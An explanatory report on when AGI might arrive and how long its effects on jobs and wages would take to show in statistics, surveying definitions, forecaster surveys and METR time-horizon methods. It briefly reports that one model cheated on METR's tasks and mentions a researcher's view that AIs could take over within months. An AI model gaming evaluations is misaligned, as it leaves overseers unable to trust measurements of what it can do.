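# How soon the effects of AGI on jobs and wages could be observed: ten years or fifty

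## What would it mean to observe an effect of AGI on jobs and wages?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Economists, AI researchers and company executives have long argued about how it would affect employment and pay, and when. Two people may both expect AGI to cut wages, but one may expect proof by about 2036 and the other by about 2076.

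*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, names three camps. "The alarmed" expect AI to substitute for a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. "The patient" expect AI to displace and complement workers gradually, over several decades or longer. "The excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. The alarmed and the patient have factual disagreements about how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be for employers to adopt. But some of the gap between a ten-year and a fifty-year forecast arises because forecasters use the same word for different events, and so count the years to different points.

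### What counts as AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in use. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that performs "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another, "transformative AI", means AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI meets that last definition only once it has had those effects, so the lag between its arrival and its effects is zero by definition.

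Many of the dates in public discussion come from surveys of AI researchers, which use two other terms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour occurs when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both terms, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to set aside work for which being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury.

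Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economic model of the approach to AGI, uses the term for AI that performs all cognitive tasks at human level. This covers the work of an accountant who does everything on a computer, but not most of a plumber's work. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a regular survey of experts and skilled forecasters, explicitly excludes work like the plumber's. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* defines AGI as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks, which includes plumbing.

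If, for illustration, software could do every desk job by 2030 but no robot could replumb a bathroom until 2045, AGI would arrive in 2030 under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and in 2045 under Epoch AI's. Two forecasters using these definitions could therefore give dates fifteen years apart while agreeing about what machines will be able to do and when.

| Definition | Accountant's work | Plumber's work | Condition on cost or use |
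|---|---|---|---|
| *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*: all cognitive tasks at human level | Included | Mostly left out | None in the definition |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Included | Left out | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| HLMI, from Grace and colleagues: every task | Included | Included | Cheaper than people; adoption irrelevant |
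| Full automation of labour, from Grace and colleagues: every occupation | Included | Included | Cheaper than people; adoption irrelevant |
| Epoch AI: all labour tasks | Included | Included | None in the definition |

Whether a definition of AGI includes a cost condition matters a good deal for wages. An AI accountant that costs four times as much as a human one would satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but few firms would buy it to save money, so it could arrive without taking anyone's job. HLMI is defined as cheaper than human workers, so it would undercut the human accountant from the day it existed.

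Forecast dates do not follow neatly from how broadly AGI is defined. The closest item to plumbing in the 2023 survey was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which respondents expected to become feasible in 17 years, or about 2040. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. These dates seem inconsistent, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ, but suggest that thinking through particular occupations may have pushed people's answers later, or that some respondents counted physical work in "occupations" but not in "tasks". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, asked in spring 2026 about a narrower AGI whose definition leaves out plumbing, gave a median of 2050. Their question was when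 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which allows time for people to be convinced. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, not trades such as plumbing.

### From arrival to detection

A forecaster who has defined AGI must also specify which event the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability existence begins when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when companies have built that ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the transformation, so a prediction of "AGI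 by 2030" and a prediction of "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right.

For jobs and wages, it helps to split the transformation stage into the effect and its detection, which the word "measurably" combines. Employers may hold down pay for years before any data set shows it. The stages are then arrival, deployment, a change in pay or employment, and detection, when someone can see the change in data and attribute it to AI.

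If a company builds a system that can do an accountant's job but for some months only its own staff use it, her pay won't change in that time. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Once the system is on sale, her firm tries it on a few clients, works out who is liable for its mistakes, rewrites its procedures and decides not to replace the next two people who leave. The first effect on the labour market is that two jobs are never advertised. Her own salary may keep rising for a while before her raises shrink. A statistical agency then surveys employers and publishes the results, and an economist has to show that accountants would have earned more without AI, even though interest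 rates, offshoring or a recession may also have held their pay down.

The delays add up:

detection date = arrival date + years to deployment + years for pay or jobs to respond + years for statistics to show it

With invented numbers, someone who expects proof in ten years might calculate 2030 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 2036, and someone who expects it in fifty might calculate 2045 + 20 + 6 + 5 = 2076. Of the forty years between them, fifteen come from the arrival date and seventeen from deployment. If the second person accepted 2030 as the arrival date but changed nothing else, they would still not expect proof until 2061.

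The sum is only a rough guide. Steps can overlap, which shortens the total. Firms already use weaker AI, for example, and some of the software, training and legal groundwork would carry over. Uncertainty tends to lengthen the total. If two successive, independent delays each have a median of seven years and an exponential distribution (many short waits, a few very long ones), the median for both together is about 17 years rather than 14. History also leaves the length of the deployment step uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but also that software spreads far faster than electric motors did and that a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment.

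Even careful people quote a forecast of one step as a forecast of another. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to disregard adoption. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, which is another of the explanations that Grace and colleagues offer for the date of 2116. For individual tasks, the survey's "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to, which is a step before such a system arrives. Reading 2047 as the year in which machines take everyone's job ignores the steps between machines being able to do the work and people losing their jobs.

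### The figures in which an effect would appear

The effect of AGI on wages is the difference between what people earn and what they would have earned without it. Nobody can observe what they would have earned, so economists look for signs of the effect in official statistics, all of which have gaps.

The *unemployment rate* is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Under the official American definitions, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, people without work generally count as unemployed only if they have actively looked for it in the past four weeks. The rate therefore stops counting an unemployed accountant who gives up looking, and an accountant who does one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed.

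The *labour force participation rate* is the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work. It falls if the accountant stops looking for work, but not if she loses her job and keeps searching. It also falls for ordinary reasons such as retirement.

*Real wages* are pay adjusted for prices, and their average can rise because low-paid people have lost their jobs. Howard, Rich and Tracy, in *Pandemic pushed the U.S. into recession … and hourly wages rose?*, explain how this happened in 2020, when American unemployment rose from 4.4% to 14.8% and average hourly earnings grew faster. In their example, three people earn $20.60, $18.72 and $10.50 an hour. When the lowest-paid one loses his job, the average rises 18%, from $16.61 to $19.66, although nobody's pay has gone up. If AI removed junior staff first, average pay would rise in the same way in the occupations it was shrinking.

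The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The official American figure was 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (2026). The share can fall while every worker's pay rises, if output rises faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* lists other limits of the measure, which combines a chief executive's pay with a clerk's and assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. The labour share also moves with the business cycle, falling by about 1.3 percentage points on average in the three quarters after a recession ends.

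*Employment by occupation* comes closest to what the accountant and the plumber would want to know. The main American source covers about 830 occupations, but each release pools three years of surveys, so sudden changes show up only gradually, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*. Self-employed plumbers do not appear in the data. The classification of occupations also changes sometimes, and the Bureau does not encourage using the series to track change over time.

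Some people have tried to define in advance what would count as an effect. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (Precariat Musings, 2026) describes a public wager that runs to February 2029. Its conditions include whether American unemployment goes above 18% and whether employment in professional and business services falls by more than 35% from its February 2026 level. Changes that large would be visible without subtle statistics, but most of the effects that economists argue about would never reach these thresholds. Crossing one would also not show that AI was the cause, since the pandemic took unemployment most of the way to 18% in a matter of weeks.

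### Today's AI and AGI

For now, economists can measure only the effects of AI that falls short of these definitions. The AI company Anthropic tracks how people use AI today in its Economic Index, and separately presents scenarios for what more capable AI might do in *What will our economic future look like?* Research on the effects of today's AI is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews one study that finds a 16% relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that AI could do or already does. Another study it reviews finds no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations.

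What this implies about AGI is disputed. Many economists treat a modest effect now as a guide to later effects. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* sets out the historical case for that view. The steam engine, electricity and the cash machine all prompted predictions of mass unemployment that did not come true, because new industries and roles appeared. Korinek replies in the same article that intelligent machines could also learn the new jobs and do them more efficiently, which would leave displaced workers nothing to switch to.

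*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models an economy in which labour stays scarce relative to capital, and wages stay high, as long as automation remains below a threshold. Past the threshold, labour is no longer scarce and wages can collapse. If the real economy works like that, wages would be healthy in 2026 whether or not a collapse was coming, so wage data from below the threshold cannot show whether one is.

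Present data are more informative about the middle of the chain, where employers take up a new system and hiring changes as a result. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) try to use such data in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which models how AI capabilities could affect wages, the labour share and unemployment between 2026 and 2030. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which of their scenarios is unfolding, though unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals before the scenarios diverge more sharply closer to 2030.

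## When do forecasters expect AGI to arrive?

Central estimates for the arrival of AGI range from 2027 to 2050, depending on who is forecasting and what they count as AGI. Both hypothetical arrival dates in the calculation above, 2030 and 2045, therefore have support from real forecasters. Most people who forecast regularly have moved their dates earlier since 2022, but they started from very different estimates, and some are predicting events that would not affect an accountant's job at all.

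### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and each year from 2022 to 2024. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2027 and a 50% chance that it would exist by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the forecast had reached 50% only by 2060.

Researchers answered the fourth edition of the survey in December 2024, but it was not published until September 2026. They gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. That date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to about 2060, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two editions. The same researchers put full automation of labour at 2098, so there is still an odd gap, now 56 years, between the two forecasts.

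Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how her team tries to avoid a biased sample. They write to every researcher they can find who has published at six leading venues, keep the topic vague in the invitation and pay people to reply. For the newest edition they sent 19,874 invitations, had replies from 10% and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The leading AI companies now publish less at those venues, so their staff are probably still under-represented. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. Both gaps suggest that a representative sample would give a date somewhat before 2042.

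AI Impacts, which runs the survey, asks some respondents for the year by which HLMI will have a given probability of existing, and others for the probability that it will exist by a given year. Grace found in earlier editions that the two wordings produce different answers, so she keeps both. Each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. To get one date from these, analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and another is certain of 2075. Averaging their dates gives 2055, which both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance that HLMI will exist by any given year from 2035 to 2074, so the "50% date" is 2035 if the analyst wants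 the first year that reaches 50%, and 2075 if the analyst wants the first year that exceeds it.

The more serious weakness of the 2042 date is its age. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that in December 2024 the researchers' median date for AI solving an unsolved maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, the same month that AI Impacts published the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. The 2054 date was inconsistent with the 2042 date even when the researchers gave it, since machines that can do every task by 2042 could also solve such a problem by then. Grace's team shows most questions to a random fraction of respondents, so different people may have supplied the two dates, but random samples of the same group should not contradict each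 other by twelve years. Grace says that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

Researchers who answered a looser question more recently gave much earlier dates. Cybernews polled 103 of them between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. This definition doesn't require the system to do every task or to cost less than a worker, so a researcher could answer "it exists" without expecting any firm to replace its accountants with it. With only 103 respondents, the 22.3% could easily be eight points too high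 or too low, even if Cybernews had drawn the sample at random.

### Panels and forecasting websites

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good track records. The experts' median forecast for AGI is 2050, the furthest date among the central estimates. That survey round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

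The panel's answers need careful reading because the Institute sometimes asks members to predict what the panel will say later. For one question about the state of AI in 2030, it originally reported a 23% chance of a "rapid progress" scenario, then corrected the wording after complaints. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement of the panel, now gives the result as the average expert's prediction that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. An answer near 23% could come from an expert who saw a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, or from one with the very different belief that 2030 would certainly be a borderline case, with about a quarter of the panel calling progress rapid.

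Metaculus is a website where members of the public enter forecasts on dated questions. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI there fell from 50 years to five, counted from 2025, under both the site's "weak" and "strong" definitions. This puts arrival at about 2030. That date is best treated as approximate, because the figure comes from a footnote and language models did most of the report's drafting, with researchers directing and checking them.

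Metaculus forecasters give a date of 2030 for AGI even on questions that include a robotics test, while the Institute's experts give 2050 on a definition that leaves out physical work. The definition that is stricter in this respect has the earlier date, so differences in definition can't fully explain the gap. Differences in who makes the forecasts probably explain some of it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Metaculus as aggressive about AI and popular in communities where belief in near-term AGI is strong. According to the same critique, Metaculus forecasters expect a reliable, general household robot no earlier than mid-2032, which suggests that they expect AI to replace plumbers a little later than accountants.

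### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the best-known early dates and revises them every few months. It forecasts its own milestones:

- *Automated Coder*: an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
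- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: roughly, the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)*: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

Only TED-AI covers the accountant's work. An Automated Coder could exist inside one company for some time without affecting her.

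In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding in 2027, the year they then considered most likely. At the end of December 2025 they moved their dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034, and that Kokotajlo's own prediction was "around 2030".

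The dates then moved earlier again, three times in eight months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in the spring, moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and that of Eli Lifland, a co-author, from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians for Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Their ranges differ far more than their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland's forecast therefore leaves a 10% chance that AI will still not have replaced the programmers at a leading AI company by October 2070.

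The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their forecasts changed mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. The team wanted to publish quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

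Both of the later updates are conditional. The August forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecasters themselves call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, which would break these assumptions. If governments or companies did slow down in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared, that would neither confirm nor refute the forecast. The unconditional date, which is the one that matters for planning around jobs and wages, must be somewhat later than the published one, by an amount that depends on politics.

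Some people who agree with the direction of the change think it went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He argues that the METR estimate should not have surprised anyone who had taken the companies' statements seriously, and that forecasters who moved their dates by years in November had therefore been ignoring evidence they already had. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

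### Dates from individuals

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave three days of talks in November 2026 and recorded an interview. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security improve. The 6 to 12 months is his estimate of when a takeover becomes possible, not his median for AGI, but it implies that he thinks extremely capable AI may be very close.

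Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to "autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028, as quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Anthropic similarly predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one would have been better and considers it unlikely to come true.

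In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He reserves the remaining 25% partly for the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly for the view of some smart people that AI is a normal technology that will develop at a normal pace.

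Specific dates from well-known sceptics are harder to find. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called the narrative of *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", but The Independent reports no alternative date from him. After the AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said many other people had done the same as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of reporting in The Guardian. Within months, the AI Futures Project was moving its dates earlier. Most numerical estimates of a late arrival come from panels and surveys, or from the late tails of forecasts like Lifland's.

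| Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Newer edition, December 2024, from Portfolio | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI that outdoes top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050 |
| Metaculus, 2025, from Sarma and colleagues | "Weak" and "strong" AGI | About 2030 |
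| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030, if companies go as fast as they can |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down |

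### Why the dates differ

Definitions explain some of the spread in the table, since an Automated Coder is a much less demanding milestone than HLMI, but they don't explain all of it. Alexander and the Forecasting Research Institute both leave out physical work, yet their central dates are 16 years apart. The Institute's definition is stricter in other ways, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

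Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Nearly all expected AI to get better at coding, maths and eventually AI development, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about how soon it would happen and what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

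Company leaders may predict early dates partly because they raise enormous sums on the promise of powerful AI and benefit when investors believe them. But the AI Futures Project notes that some company researchers it respects predict automated AI research sooner than it does, both in public and in private, where predictions do little for fundraising. Company staff also see new models before anyone else does. However, people who think AGI is forty years away are less likely to take a job building it, so even sincere and well-informed staff are a self-selected group. The AI Futures Project's own reputation is tied to an early date, which might tempt it to keep one, but in December 2025 it moved its dates later when progress looked slow.

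None of this fully explains the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They may disagree about whether current methods are enough. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might suffice and 19.4% thought they would. But researchers who think a breakthrough is needed don't necessarily give late dates. Since 66% of the sample thought AGI was already here or would come within five years, at least 18% must have held both views. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

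### How earlier forecasts turned out

Hardly any AGI forecasts have come due, so forecasters' records consist mostly of smaller predictions. In October 2026, Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

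Forecasters made large errors on particular questions. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, more than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027.

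One survey's predictions for 2025 were more accurate. In aggregate, they were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey tracks something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, so it may have attracted people who already followed AI closely.

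Bold public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website, grades what its editors consider the loudest claims about AI in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By early September 2026 it had settled five claims and marked four as misses. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five claims chosen for being loud are a poor sample. The site also marks a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, so company leaders can do badly there and well in Todd's comparison.

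Hinton's and Altman's failed predictions were about work. Todd found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Forecasters have recently expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, while some of the most prominent predictions about AI's effect on jobs came too early. A good record of predicting capabilities is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about jobs.

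Accurate forecasts of AI progress are also weaker evidence about AGI dates than they look. Benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue have all risen together, so a forecaster who assumed that AI would improve quickly would have done well on all of them, and five accurate answers may reflect that single assumption. Benchmarks also don't measure everything that AGI needs. Earlier in 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that the speed-up AI gave to programmers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point.

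That objection has weakened somewhat since then. Lifland and colleagues say that if METR's November estimate is right, the acceleration from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario, although this measures overall progress at one company rather than programmers' speed. Todd had also expected a larger gap between benchmark problems with known answers and new mathematics, and AI crossed it within months. However, the METR estimate surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Since the group was that far off over three months, its forecasts for 2027 could also be wrong, in either direction.

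The early forecasts will be easy to check. Unless someone deliberately slows development, it will be clear by the end of 2027 whether the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher by that date was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 cannot be shown to be too early until that year, but it could be shown to be far too late if AGI arrives well before then.

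## Which evidence moves the expected arrival earlier, and how strong is it?

People who expect AGI before 2030 rely mainly on measurements of software work: the length of the programming tasks AI can finish, how much it speeds up programmers, and how much it speeds up AI research as a whole. These measurements bear on other desk jobs, such as accounting, only if AI that can do its own research would soon learn to do those jobs too. This case for early AGI can therefore fail either because the measurements are wrong or because progress in software doesn't carry over to other jobs.

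### METR's time horizon

METR, whose November estimate changed many forecasts, also produces one of the best-known graphs in AI forecasting. The blog emptysqua.re describes how METR times skilled people on software and research tasks. People earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, which limits the influence of one very slow person. AI models then try the same tasks with no time limit.

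Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR can fit a curve to each model's results and find the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. That length is the model's time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon at 80% succeeds on about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

METR's time-horizon method puts very different models on one scale. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, explains that ordinary benchmarks can't do this because AI soon gets nearly everything right, and scores on the harder tests that follow aren't comparable. METR's original set ranged from 66 tasks lasting one to 30 seconds to problems that occupy an expert for a full working day. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that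 the model is expected to complete half the time. It was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months.

Growth has been faster since then. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, put it at about tenfold a year for recent models, or a doubling every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past data and checking which best predicted data left out of the fit. Growth had sped up on three of its four measures, including METR's 50% horizon. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That kind of improvement may happen only once. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027,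 because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly.

It is hard to know whether growth slowed, because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. The 80% horizon reached four hours in early 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so METR has few tasks for measuring models that can do a day's work. METR (2026) said in January that the set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In June it did not regard any of its three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, because the model cheated. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out and more than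 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Forecasters now sometimes estimate the horizon indirectly, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Benjamin Todd applied the rule to Anthropic's version of the index and estimated that the strongest models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks on which the rule was tested.

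Even if we could measure time horizons perfectly, we would not know which horizon corresponds to AGI. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast when its Automated Coder, the AI that could replace a company's programmers, would arrive. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues said it was unclear which horizon that milestone requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Earlier in the year, the project had reported that Kokotajlo was lowering his own requirement from three years to one. The table below shows how much the choice of horizon matters, starting from four hours in April 2026 and counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

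| Horizon required, at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 3.5 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.0 | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.6 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2032 |

The dates span more than four years and concern software. An accountant might lose a client by failing to coax out missing receipts in a ten-minute phone call, and time horizons measured on coding tasks don't cover that kind of work. Second Thoughts concluded in 2025 that METR's study had little to do with AGI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. Faster growth since then has weakened the case against those forecasts, but the study still seems to have little to do with AGI.

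### The coding uplift model

Partly because of these problems, the AI Futures Project changed its preferred method in August 2026. It now extrapolates coding uplift, the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. The model assumes that this gain grows exponentially:

(uplift after *t* months − 1) = (uplift now − 1) × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time)

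Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of an Automated Coder |
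|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Threshold is 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x and gain doubles every 10 months | 8.9 | 89 | Early 2034 |

The threshold matters least, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. Most of the uncertainty comes from the present uplift and the doubling time, and there is no good data on either.

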